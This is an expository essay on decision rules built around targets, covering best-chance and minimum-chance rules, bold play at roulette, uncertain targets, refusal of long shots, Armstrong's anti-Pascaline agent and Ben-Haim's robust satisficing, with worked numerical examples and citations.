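An agent that already has enough can only lose by gambling. An agent that doesn't have enough will certainly fail unless something changes, so it needs risk. *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026) works this out for an investor with one period left and one asset, which is equally likely to go up or down. The investor can at most double their money or lose all of it. With a goal of 100, the best choices are:

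| Wealth | Best choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | Take no risk | 100% |
| 80 | Risk 20, and end with 100 or 60 | 50% |
| 60 | Risk 40, and end with 100 or 20 | 50% |
| 40 | Anything, since 100 is out of reach | 0% |

The investor takes just enough risk to reach the goal if the asset's price moves in their favour. An investor further from the goal has to risk more.

With more time and more chances to trade, the investor can raise the chance of reaching the target above 50%, but still ends up with either the target or nothing. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) calls this "essentially an all-or-nothing strategy". *Hedging Goals* (2021) gives an example in which the investor starts with two-thirds of the goal and can buy a risky asset with an average growth rate of 6% and a volatility of 20%. The strategy with the best chance of reaching the goal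 has about a 25% chance of losing everything.

The change in attitude is especially easy to see when payoffs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance of reaching the target is then

P(X ≥ t) = Φ((μ − t)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most z. The number inside the brackets is Roy's ratio, so for normal payoffs his approximate criterion gives exactly the right ranking. With a target of 10, the chances are:

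| Average payoff | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 30.9% |

More spread lowers the chance of reaching the target if an option's average is above it, and raises the chance if the average is below it. An agent whose options all average below the target will therefore accept a lower average in exchange for enough extra spread. If the target is 10 and outcomes are normally distributed, an option with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 6 succeeds 15.9% of the time, compared with 2.3% for an option with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.

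The normal formula is unreliable for long shots, though, because almost all of their spread comes from a single rare outcome. With a target of 9 and a long shot that pays 100,000, the formula gives a chance of success of about 51%, but the true chance is 0.1%.

The same reversal can cause trouble in a company. Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility*, point out that executives who give managers fixed targets in effect tell them to adopt a step-shaped utility function. A manager who is well behind near the end of the year then has a reason to gamble with the company's money, even if the owners would rather accept a modest shortfall.

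### Do hungry animals gamble?

A small bird in winter must eat enough during the day to survive the night. Suppose it can choose between a steady source of food and a variable one with the same average. The best-chance rule predicts that it will choose the steady source if the average is more than it needs, and the variable one if the average is less, because then only an unusually good day will keep it alive. Stephens derived this prediction in 1981, and biologists call it the energy-budget rule.

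*Irrational risk aversion in an ant* traces the idea to experiments by Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, a North American bird. The juncos could feed at a station that always gave the same number of seeds or at one where the number varied around the same average. They preferred the steady station when they had energy to spare and the variable one when they were short of energy.

Later results are much less consistent. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, lizards that fed every day preferred the constant option, and lizards that had gone 48 hours without food chose the variable one more often, as the rule predicts. The mice in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* shifted in the opposite direction, from indifference to risk when they had enough food and water to avoiding it when deprived of either. The rats in *Risk preferences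 depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* avoided risky patches when the next patch was close. When it was far away, which made food harder to get, they became indifferent to risk but didn't seek it. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* concludes that the extensive literature on the rule offers only weak support for it.

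Some of the failures may come from how experimenters test the rule. The rule concerns whether an animal can expect to meet its needs, and a hungry laboratory mouse isn't necessarily facing starvation. According to the mouse study, its results contradict the rule only if deprivation amounts to a negative energy budget. The ant study describes work by Lim and colleagues, who argue that the rule is often misread as a simple switch and that indifference returns when the energy budget is very low or very high. The normal formula gives the same result. For example, with a requirement of 10 and an average of 30, an animal almost certainly survives whether the standard deviation is 1 or 4.

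We also learn little about rare large gains from these experiments, because the animals' options had equal averages and varied only moderately. The experiments do show a setting where the best-chance rule would make sense. If falling short by a little is as fatal as falling short by a lot, an animal loses nothing by giving up an inadequate meal for a very small chance of an adequate one.

### Bold play

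Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied an agent that can gamble repeatedly. In the story behind their problem, as Shepp (2009) retells it, the mafia will kill a gambler who doesn't repay a debt. The gambler has part of the money and can raise the rest only at a casino, where the odds favour the house.

Suppose the gambler has 10 and needs 20, and can bet on black at American roulette. The wheel has 18 black numbers, 18 red ones and two green zeros, so the chance of winning is 18/38, as R-bloggers' *In three months, I'll be in Vegas* (2013) explains. Staking all 10 on one spin succeeds 47.4% of the time. Alternatively, the gambler could bet 1 at a time until they have either 20 or nothing. If r = 20/18 is the chance of losing a spin divided by the chance of winning it, this succeeds with probability

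(r^10 − 1)/(r^20 − 1) = 1/(r^10 + 1) ≈ 25.9%.

Small bets do worse because they put more money at stake in total, and the house takes an average of 1/19 of every stake. A single bet of 10 costs the gambler about 0.53 on average. Unit bets go on for about 92 spins on average and cost about 4.83. Since the gambler finishes with either 20 or nothing, each unit of expected loss lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. A fair game would give a 50% chance, and an expected loss of 4.83 lowers that to 25.9%.

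Dubins and Savage called the better strategy bold play. The gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, writes the stake as min{f, 1 − f}, where f is the gambler's money as a fraction of the target. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy has a better chance of success when each bet is at even money and the chance of winning is below one half. For a target of 20 at roulette, the chances are:

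| Starting money | Bold play | Bets of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.4% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 47.4% | 25.9% |
| 15 | 72.3% | 53.4% |

Other strategies can do as well as bold play. A gambler with 12.5 who plays boldly stakes 7.5. They could instead stake 2.5, which takes them to 15 or 10, and play boldly from there. Both plans succeed 59.2% of the time. Schweinsberg showed that if the casino limits the size of bets, staking as much as the limit allows isn't always the best strategy.

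Roulette also offers a long shot, a bet on a single number, which wins with probability 1/38 and pays 35 times the stake. Its average loss is 1/19 of the stake, the same as for a bet on black. A gambler with 10 who needs 20 can stake about 0.29 on one number, enough to win the missing 10, and after each loss raise the stake just enough that the next win would bring the total to 20. If the casino accepts stakes of any size, this succeeds about 48.1% of the time, slightly more often than a single bet of 10 on black. The gambler often wins before staking the full 10, which lowers the average amount bet and therefore the average loss. The best-chance agent does not refuse long shots as such, and here it would choose a series of them over the single bet on black.

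When the odds favour the gambler, bold play is a mistake. Virtual Laboratories' *Red and Black* shows that in this case the chance of reaching the target approaches 1 as the bets get smaller. If each even-money bet has a 51% chance of winning, the gambler reaches the target 51% of the time with a single bet of 10, 59.9% with bets of 1, and 98.2% with bets of 0.1.

A best-chance agent can accept a repeated gamble that it would refuse as a one-off. Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* returns to the St Petersburg game. At a price of $1 million, a player has only about one chance in 524,000 of coming out ahead in a single game. But because the expected payoff is infinite, the chance of being ahead approaches 1 as the number of games grows, whatever the price. An agent with unlimited credit that wants the best chance of coming out ahead should therefore agree to a long enough series, which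 at $1 million a game means roughly 2^1,000,000 games.

### When the agent is unsure of its target

Few people know their target exactly. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) gives the example of a company that wants to satisfy its customers but can only guess what they require. The target is then a random quantity, T, and the agent maximises P(X ≥ T), the probability that its outcome X reaches the target.

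If T is independent of the payoff, this is the same as maximising expected utility. Let u(x) = P(T ≤ x), the chance that a payoff of x is enough. Because of the independence, learning that the payoff turned out to be x reveals nothing about T, so the chance of success given that payoff is still u(x). Averaging over all possible payoffs gives

P(X ≥ T) = E[u(X)].

The argument also works in reverse. One can rescale a bounded utility function that never decreases to run from 0 to 1 and read it as a probability distribution for the target, provided any jumps are of the kind a distribution function allows. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, established this equivalence, and Bordley and LiCalzi extended it to Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice. They conclude that nobody can tell from an agent's choices whether it is maximising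 expected utility or its chance of meeting an uncertain target.

The equivalence also shows why the capped-payoff score, divided by t, is the chance of reaching a target equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and t. If payoffs are never negative, a payoff x below t is enough with probability x/t, and a payoff of t or more is always enough. So u(x) = min(x, t)/t, and therefore

P(X ≥ T) = E[min(X, t)]/t.

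Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the agent makes the same choices as a capped-payoff agent. With t = 9, the sure 8 succeeds with probability 8/9 and the long shot with probability 0.001. An agent that knew its target was exactly 9 would give up the 8 for the long shot, but this agent keeps the 8 because it will probably be enough.

An agent is cautious if each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before. In terms of targets, this means low targets are more likely than high ones. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this a pessimistic benchmark, since the agent expects the result it has to match to be poor. It thinks a modest payoff will probably be enough, so it has little reason to gamble for more.

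The equivalence needs a ceiling on utility, because no probability can exceed 1. Castagnoli and Li Calzi handle utility functions without a ceiling by considering only a limited range of prizes. On a menu where no payoff exceeds 100,000, a maximiser of expected payoff chooses as if its target were equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100,000. It gives up a sure 9 for the long shot because it acts as though 9 has a 0.009% chance of meeting the target. As the range of possible prizes grows, that chance falls towards zero.

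### Which long shots does it refuse?

The equivalence gives a simple test for refusal. Suppose every possible target is above zero, so that getting nothing is never enough, and T is still independent of the payoff. A long shot that pays H with probability p succeeds with probability p × P(T ≤ H). This approaches p as the prize grows and never exceeds it. A sure payoff s succeeds with probability P(T ≤ s). The agent therefore refuses every long shot with

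p < P(T ≤ s),

however large H is.

If P(T ≤ s) is zero, there is no such protection. The sure payoff then never succeeds, while any long shot with a large enough prize has some chance of success, even if p is one in a trillion. So there is a level of p below which the agent refuses every long shot in favour of s exactly when it thinks there is some chance that s is enough. For a sure payoff of 8, the level depends on its beliefs as follows:

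| What the agent believes about its target | Chance that 8 is enough | Long shots it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 9 | 0 | None with a large enough prize |
| Equally likely anywhere from 8.5 to 9.5 | 0 | None with a large enough prize |
| 5 with probability 1%, otherwise 9 | 1% | Those with p below 1% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 9 | 88.9% | Those with p below 88.9% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | Those with p below 0.0008% |
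| Exactly 8 | 100% | All with p below 1 |

Uncertainty about the target isn't enough to make the agent refuse a long shot. An agent that places its target somewhere between 8.5 and 9.5 still knows that 8 falls short. But if it gives a target of 5 a 1% chance, it refuses a one-in-a-thousand long shot, even if the other 99% is on a target of a quadrillion instead of 9.

The test also explains why an agent whose utility has a ceiling may still take a long shot. An agent with the utility function x/(x + 100,000) gives up a sure 9 for the long shot because it acts as though 9 will almost certainly fall short of its target.

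If the target may be zero or lower, the agent can meet it even with a losing ticket. Let z be the probability that getting nothing is enough. However large the prize, the long shot succeeds with probability at most p + (1 − p)z, so the agent refuses it whenever p is less than (P(T ≤ s) − z)/(1 − z). The agent can refuse only if there is some chance that the target is above zero but no higher than s.

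None of this specifies what an agent should believe about its target. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target could be what the agent would get by walking away from the decision, a threshold of ruin that it knows only roughly, or what someone in its position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these readings completely convinces them. Bordley and LiCalzi regard the choice between describing decisions in terms of targets and in terms of utility as a matter of convenience. Someone who doubts that utility has a ceiling will therefore also doubt that any finite payoff is almost certain to reach the target.

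### When rivals' results set the target

A runner who wants to win, or a fund manager who wants to beat a competitor, has a target that depends on how someone else does. The test for refusal still applies if the rival's result is independent of the agent's own payoff, but with many rivals a sure payoff may almost never reach the target. Suppose each rival has 5 and an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000, and the agent must at least match the best of them. The agent's sure 9 succeeds only if no rival wins the 100,000. With 1,000 rivals, the 9 succeeds 36.8% of the time, so the agent refuses to swap it for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000. With 7,000 rivals, the 9 succeeds only about 0.09% of the time, so the agent makes the swap, which succeeds 0.1% of the time.

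The test can fail when rivals' results depend on the same events as the agent's own, as they often do. Suppose the agent has 9 and its only rival has 8. The rival stakes all 8 on a number that has a one in a thousand chance of coming up and pays 8,000. If the agent keeps its 9, it stays ahead with probability 0.999. If it stakes 8 on the same number, it ends with 8,001 against the rival's 8,000, or with 1 against 0, so it stays ahead for certain. It therefore takes the long shot, even though it was already ahead and will almost certainly be left with 1. If it staked 8 on the same terms in a separate draw, its payoffs would have the same probabilities, but it would fall behind whenever the rival won and it lost.

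No utility function defined only on the agent's own payoffs can distinguish between those two bets. The agent has to consider which events bring each payoff, not just how likely each payoff is. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2005) shows that preferences that depend on events in this way can still be orderly. The key condition is Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Expected utility is the special case in which the target is independent of the options.

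Some forms of dependence between the target and the option's outcome don't change the agent's choices. Bordley and LiCalzi consider an agent that raises its target when an option turns out well, so that T = aX + (1 − a)T*, where X is the outcome, T* is an independent original target and a is less than 1. Subtracting aX from both sides of X ≥ T and dividing by 1 − a gives X ≥ T*, so each option has the same chance of reaching the adjusted target as the original one.

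*New inequalities for probability functions in the two-person red-and-black game* (2018) studies a game in which two players each try to reach a goal at the other's expense. Both stake part of their money in each round, and the chance of winning depends on the stakes. Under certain conditions on that chance, it is an equilibrium for one player to play boldly and the other timidly, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

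Preferences can become circular if the agent uses each option as the target for the other. Samuelson considered the rule of choosing whichever of two options is more likely to leave one better off, and thought its appeal superficial. Take three independent gambles, each with three equally likely payoffs. A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. An agent that follows this rule would always be willing to swap the gamble it holds for one of the other two. An agent with one fixed target avoids the circle because it gives each gamble a single score, the probability of reaching that target. With a target of 6, for example, B scores 2/3, and A and C each score 1/3.

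## Does demanding a minimum chance of reaching the target make it refuse them?

A best-chance agent that can't reach its target safely will take a long shot, however unlikely it is to succeed. The minimum-chance rule prevents this by letting the agent accept an option only if P(X ≥ t) is at least some required level, such as 95%.

With a target of 9, the sure 9 passes and the sure 8 fails. The long shot at 100,000 reaches the target one time in a thousand, so it also fails. Raising the prize doesn't change that chance. The agent has to take the sure 9, so it refuses the long shot in the strict sense. It also refuses any other gamble with more than a 5% chance of paying nothing. Simon's own rule is the special case in which the required chance is 100%.

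An agent that has exactly its target of 9 is also safe from the stranger who demands 5. Paying passes only if the stranger's promise is at least 95% likely to come true, and keeping the money passes if the threat is at most 5% likely to. The agent therefore ignores improbable promises and threats, however large they are. But it would also accept a 4% risk of losing everything it has, because the size of a loss doesn't affect whether an option passes.

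### When nothing passes, or too much does

If the only options are the sure 8 and the long shot, neither passes, and the agent needs some other way to choose. What it does then depends entirely on the fallback:

| Fallback when nothing passes | Choice |
|---|---|
| Lower the required chance until something passes | Long shot |
| Lower the target until something passes | Sure 8 |
| Maximise expected payoff | Long shot |
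| Maximise expected capped payoff | Sure 8 |
| Keep looking for other options | Neither |

Lowering the required chance until an option passes turns the rule into the best-chance rule, which picks the same long shots. Lowering the target instead favours the sure 8, which passes once the target falls to 8, while the long shot passes only when the target falls to 0. An agent that lowers the target ranks options by the highest payoff they reach with at least 95% probability, which is a form of quantile maximisation.

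The rule also doesn't determine a choice when several options pass. If an agent with a target of 9 can choose between a sure 9, a sure million, and a gamble that yields 9 in 96 cases out of 100, it may take any of them. Until someone adds a tie-breaker, an observer who knows only the target and the required chance can't predict which.

Simon's agent takes the first satisfactory option it finds, so the size of the prize has no influence on its choice. A more common tie-breaker is to take the highest expected payoff among the options that pass. This brings large prizes back whenever they come with a safe enough option:

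| Option | Chance of at least 9 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Sure 9, plus a 0.1% chance of another 100,000 | 100% | 109 |
| 9 with probability 95%, 100,000 with probability 0.1%, otherwise 0 | 95.1% | 108.55 |
| Long shot | 0.1% | 100 |

The agent rejects the long shot on its own but chooses the second option over the sure 12. It would do this for any extra prize above 3,000. Without the second option, it would choose the third and accept a 4.9% chance of getting nothing. In effect, it is willing to use the permitted 5% risk of failure to pursue large prizes. A capped-payoff agent with the same target scores the third option at 8.559 and keeps the 12.

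### Learning which options pass

So far the agent has known each option's chances. In *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2017) study an agent that has to learn these chances by trial. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, whose payoffs follow unknown probabilities. The agent pulls one arm per round and divides its pulls between trying out arms and using those that seem good.

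In one version of their problem, the agent has a payoff threshold M and a required success probability Π. An arm is satisfying if it pays at least M with probability Π or more, which is the minimum-chance rule. A third number, δ, is how much doubt the agent tolerates about whether an arm is satisfying. With M = 9, Π = 95% and δ = 5%, the agent wants to be at least 95% confident that its arm pays 9 or more at least 95% of the time.

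Researchers usually measure performance by regret, the total expected payoff the agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. Reverdy and colleagues instead define regret by how far the chosen arm falls below the requirement, and they count it only in rounds where the agent isn't confident enough that the arm is satisfying. If the agent requires certainty (δ = 0), it never stops exploring, and its regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. If it tolerates some doubt, it can settle on acceptable arms after a finite time, and its total regret can stay below a fixed limit however long it plays.

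These results assume that at least one arm is satisfying, since otherwise regret grows without limit. The algorithms still have to choose an arm when none seems good enough. Reverdy and colleagues give each arm an optimistic score, which is its estimated value plus an allowance for uncertainty. The agent may pull any arm whose score reaches the threshold, including the one it pulled last. If no score reaches the threshold, it pulls the arm with the highest score.

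For normally distributed payoffs with a known spread, an arm meets the requirement if its average payoff is far enough above M. At Π = 95%, Roy's ratio, (μ − M)/σ, must be at least 1.645. An arm with a ratio of 1.145 succeeds about 87% of the time, so it falls short. With δ = 5%, an upper bound proved by Reverdy and colleagues implies that after about 73 pulls of this arm, the agent has at most a 5% chance of choosing it again. If the agent insists on certainty, the corresponding bound on the expected number of pulls is about 246 over a thousand rounds and 488 over a million. Arms that just miss the requirement take longer to rule out. With δ = 5%, the bound for an arm that succeeds 93.9% of the time is about 1,800 pulls.

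The long shot fails this test easily, because its ratio stays near zero however large the prize is. But the same paper treats a version in which an arm is satisfying if its average payoff reaches a threshold. That is the content-on-average rule, which accepts the long shot at a threshold of 9. Reverdy and colleagues recommend this version for cases like an animal's daily food, where many small rewards add up. It works less well if the rewards are rare, because an animal that took the long shot 100 times a day would get nothing on 90% of days.

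### Small chances that add up

A long shot that falls below the minimum chance on its own can meet it as part of a series. If each play has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, 2,995 independent plays give a 95% chance of at least one win. An agent that requires a 95% chance of reaching its target refuses every play if it judges them separately, but accepts the series if it judges them together and one win is enough to reach the target.

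*Anti-Pascaline agent* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that discards very unlikely extremes. For each plan, the agent finds the level of utility that the plan has at most a small chance ε of reaching or exceeding, and counts anything higher as no better than that level. It treats the worst outcomes the same way, then chooses the plan with the highest expected value. Unlike the minimum-chance agent, it refuses only the rarest gains. With ε at 1%, a one-in-a-thousand long shot is worth nothing to it, whatever the prize. But a 2% chance counts in full, so the agent gives up a sure 9 for a 2% chance of 1,000.

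Armstrong tests the design with coupons that cost almost nothing and usually pay 1 if they win. The agent can either choose a plan for all its purchases in advance or judge each coupon when the offer arrives. With ε at 1%, the results are:

| Offer | Chance of winning anything if it buys | Planning in advance | Judging each offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coupon with a 0.75% chance | 0.75% | Declines | Declines |
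| Two such coupons | 1.49% | Buys both | Declines both |
| One coupon with a 1.5% chance | 1.5% | Buys | Buys |
| A 50% chance of getting that offer | 0.75% | Declines | Buys if offered |

The agent that judges each coupon separately misses a purchase in the second case that it would have planned to make, and in the fourth it makes one that it would have planned to avoid. Armstrong concludes that an agent setting ε for short-sighted helpers would sometimes want it lower than its own, sometimes higher and sometimes the same.

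The agent's plan for one offer can depend on another offer that never arrives. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent sees a coupon with a 0.75% chance of paying 1 or a coupon with a 1.5% chance of paying 2. Buying whichever appears gives a 1.125% chance of winning something, so the agent plans to buy either. If the second coupon instead has a 1.05% chance of winning, the overall chance falls to 0.9% and the agent plans to buy neither. Its decision about the first coupon changes even though that coupon is the same. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, because the choice depends on what would have happened had the coin landed the other way.

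A commenter on Armstrong's post objected to the whole approach. With ε at 1%, the agent won't pay 1 for a 0.5% chance of 400, even though the gamble is worth 2 on average. The commenter argued that anyone who approves of this doesn't really value the prize at 400, and should use a utility function that reflects what they do value. Armstrong replied that any fixed cap on utility is arbitrary, whereas this design sets the cap according to what is very unlikely. But a fixed cap has an advantage in the coupon cases, because an agent that maximises expected capped utility later wants to buy what it planned to buy.

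Ignoring rare losses is more dangerous. Another commenter imagined a self-driving car that ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000 and therefore overtakes into oncoming traffic. If each manoeuvre carries a risk just under that, the chance of at least one crash in 10,000 manoeuvres is about 63%. The minimum-chance agent accepts a 5% risk of failure each time, so after 14 such choices it is more likely than not to have failed at least once.

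### Judging a whole life at once

The obvious fix is to apply the requirement to a whole policy or lifetime. To have a 95% chance of completing 10,000 overtaking manoeuvres without a crash, the car would have to keep the risk of a crash in each one below about 1 in 195,000. Similarly, a person could discard the best 0.5% and worst 0.5% of the ways their whole life might go, instead of discarding the extremes at every decision.

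Arguments for discarding small probabilities often start from how a person's life is likely to turn out. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that an expected-utility maximiser can needlessly face a high probability of ending up poor and close to death. He recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake.

Small probabilities can add up over a lifetime, though. Suppose someone has one chance a day for 82 years, or about 30,000 chances, to give up a modest sure payoff for a long shot, and one win would meet their target for life. If they always gamble, they have at least a 95% chance of winning once when the odds of each gamble are about 1 in 10,000 or better. At one in a billion, their chance of ever winning is only 0.003%. A 95% requirement applied to the whole life therefore still rules out gambling on extremely rare gains, but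 it allows many long shots that it would rule out if applied to each choice separately.

Zhao goes further in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time over a long series of moral decisions. If that preference should guide each choice in the series, they should also choose the highest expected value on a single occasion. This is persuasive for gambles that average out over the series. But a one-in-a-billion chance does not average out over 30,000 choices, so someone who dislikes relying on such chances can object to maximizing expected value throughout the series for the same reason.

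Stopping at one person's lifetime is also somewhat arbitrary. If 5,000 people each ignore an independent one-in-a-thousand lifetime risk of collapsing the same bridge, the bridge has a 99.3% chance of collapsing. Small chances of benefit also add up across people. According to a summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she thinks people acting together have a non-negligible chance of preventing human extinction, so discarding tiny probabilities doesn't justify neglecting its prevention.

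The agent may also struggle to stick to a lifelong plan. In the fourth coupon case, it plans to decline the coupon because it has only a 0.75% chance of both getting the offer and winning. Once the offer arrives, the chance of winning is 1.5%, and if the agent recalculates, it will want to buy. To stick to its plan, it has to bind itself in advance or keep using probabilities that it knows are out of date. Armstrong proves that information irrelevant to utility doesn't cause this problem, but news of an offer is relevant. He also acknowledges that no realistic agent can work through every possible plan for its future.

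Even for a single decision, it isn't always clear which possibilities are rare. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, each payoff has a probability below the cut-off, and someone who discards them all has nothing left to evaluate. If they instead discard possibilities only until the total discarded probability reaches ε, the answer depends on whether they start with the low payoffs or the high ones.

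Armstrong's agent avoids this by always discarding from the two ends. The minimum-chance agent avoids it too, because it adds up the probabilities of all the payoffs that reach its target. If N is 998 and the target is 9, 990 of the 1,000 possible payoffs in Pruss's game reach the target, so the game has a 99% chance of success and meets the minimum.

### When the probabilities are unknown

A 95% requirement is of little use to someone who can't tell whether an option's chance of success is 80% or 99%. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, recommends choosing the option that would still meet the target under the largest errors in its estimates. He calls this robust satisficing and bases it on info-gap decision theory, his method for making decisions under severe uncertainty.

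Suppose an option has an estimated value v, and s is the typical size of an error in that estimate. If the estimate is too high by h times s, the true value is v − hs. This still reaches the target t as long as h is no more than

(v − t)/s,

which is the option's robustness. If v is already below t, the robustness is zero. The formula has the same form as Roy's ratio, except that s measures doubt about an estimate.

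If one option has an estimated value of 20 with an error of 10, and another has an estimated value of 12 with an error of 1, their robustness at a target of 9 is 1.1 and 3. The robust satisficer therefore picks the second, despite its lower estimate. Above a target of about 11.1, it switches to the first. At a target of 15, for example, the second option has no robustness.

Ben-Haim shows that the more robust option also has the better chance of reaching the target if the values of all the options follow distributions with the same shape, after adjusting for their averages and spreads. They could all be normal, for instance, or all uniform, and the agent doesn't need to know which. But the result doesn't cover a choice between a long shot and a steady payoff, because their distributions have very different shapes.

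The method also applies to uncertain probabilities, and Ben-Haim uses it to explain the result of an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when a black ball wins $1,000, and also when a white ball does. No single estimate of the second urn's contents makes both choices maximise the chance of winning.

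A robust satisficer can make both choices. Suppose it wants at least a 40% chance of winning, guesses that the second urn is half white, and allows for twice as large a percentage error there as in the first urn. When white wins, its estimate for the first urn can be about 18% too high before the chance falls below 40%. Its estimate for the second urn can be 20% too high, which counts as only 10% because the allowed error there is twice as large. When black wins, the comparable figures are about 22% for the first urn and 10% for the second.

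Whether a robust satisficer refuses a long shot depends on which requirement it wants to protect from error. If it requires a 95% chance of getting at least 9, the long shot has no robustness, however large the prize, because its estimated chance of reaching 9 is already far below 95%.

If the agent instead requires a minimum expected payoff, as Ben-Haim does for several lotteries, it refuses long shots only if it distrusts their probabilities enough. With a minimum of 9 and a prize of 100,000, the long shot's expected payoff is 100, so the probability of winning could be 91% lower than estimated before the expected payoff fell below 9. The alternative is an apparently sure 12 that the payer might fail to deliver. Its chance of payment can be only 25% lower than estimated, so the agent takes the long shot. If the agent allows for ten times as much error in the long shot's probability, the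 long shot's robustness drops from 91% to 9.1%. It can never exceed 10%, however large the prize, so the agent keeps the 12.

Ben-Haim also lists a counterpart for optimists, opportune windfalling, in which the agent looks for large gains instead of guarding against failure. It chooses the option that needs the smallest favourable error to produce a very high payoff.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine robust satisficing in Robust Decision Making and set Ben-Haim's theory aside. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed Robust Decision Making at the RAND Corporation for long-term policy. Analysts using it simulate many possible futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. One study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies used 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

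When the evidence supports a range of probability distributions, Mogensen and Thorstad interpret the rule as a vote. An option gets a vote from each distribution on which its expected utility is satisfactory, and the option with the most votes wins. This version doesn't guarantee that the agent refuses a long shot. Suppose utility equals payoff, the satisfactory level is 9 and the long shot's probability lies somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. With a prize of 100,000, the long shot's expected payoff is at least 10 on every distribution, so it gets every vote and ties with a sure 9. If a vote instead required a 95% chance of paying at least 9, the long shot would get none.

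Counting votes requires a way to compare the sizes of sets of distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this brings back the precise probabilities the method is meant to avoid. If an agent is equally confident in a distribution that gives an event a 10% chance and one that gives it 30%, it seems committed to a single figure of 20%. One reply is that none of the distributions is uniquely correct, so a measure of how many approve isn't a probability that one of them is right. But advocates of the method often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that there is a correct distribution. The reply also doesn't work if the voters are possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

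Mogensen and Thorstad then suggest that having voters approve whatever is satisfactory, instead of naming a favourite, is better explained by the risk of vote-splitting than by Simon's reason, the effort of further search, since the analyst is comparing policies side by side. Suppose 60% of the distributions favour a policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40% favour taxes alone. If the analyst divides the combined policy into two similar versions, each may get only 30% of the first-choice votes, and taxes alone will win. Approval voting avoids this, provided each distribution approves an option by a fixed standard. But advocates of the RAND method usually judge a policy by how far it falls short of the best one available, so adding or removing an option can change which others count as satisfactory.

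A fixed standard still allows the agent to choose a policy that is worse than another in every possible future, as long as both are good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as only a necessary condition and ruling out such policies on other grounds. They think a greater obstacle is that, although approval voting may be better than counting first choices, other voting methods that need no threshold may be better still.

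## What happens if the agent picks its target by the same rule it uses to choose?

A debtor's target comes from the lender, and a small bird's from the energy it burns overnight, but an agent that simply wants enough must choose its own. It could do so with the same rule it uses to choose an option, by scoring every combination of an option and a target and adopting the one with the highest score. Under the capped-payoff rule, the agent then maximises expected payoff and takes the long shot. Under the best-chance rule, it has no preference among its options. These results, and those below without a named author, are derived from the definitions and are not published findings.

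### Why the two rules move the target in opposite directions

The menu again has a sure 9, a sure 8 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000. This is how the two rules score it at different targets:

| Target | Capped payoff: sure 9 | Sure 8 | Long shot | Chance of success: sure 9 | Sure 8 | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.008 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
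| 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.009 | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 9,000 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9 | 8 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Raising the target t never lowers the capped payoff min(x, t), so it never lowers the average either. The agent therefore loses nothing by raising its target, and it gains whenever an option might pay more than the current target. The best score on the menu is 100, which the agent gets by setting a target of 100,000 or more and taking the long shot. If the prize were larger, the agent would raise its target to match. With a target equal to the prize H, the long shot scores pH, its full expected payoff, so the agent chooses as a maximiser would. The content-on-average score, min(E[X], t), has the same weakness because it never falls as t rises either.

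In the St Petersburg game, the agent never finishes choosing a target. Each doubling of the target adds another dollar to the game's value, so there is always a better target.

An agent that adjusts its target in small steps might not choose the long shot. If it takes the sure 9 with a target of 9, raising the target to 10, 100 or 8,000 gains it nothing, because the best available score stays at 9 until the target passes 9,000. If it changes its target only when a small change improves its score, it keeps the target at 9 and keeps refusing the long shot, but only because it hasn't compared that target with much higher ones.

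The best-chance agent has the opposite incentive, because a higher target is never easier to reach. The sure 9 is certain to reach a target of 9, the sure 8 is certain to reach a target of 8, and the long shot is certain to reach a target of 0. No combination of option and target can beat 100%, so all three options tie. The agent is indifferent among them, and its rule permits the long shot.

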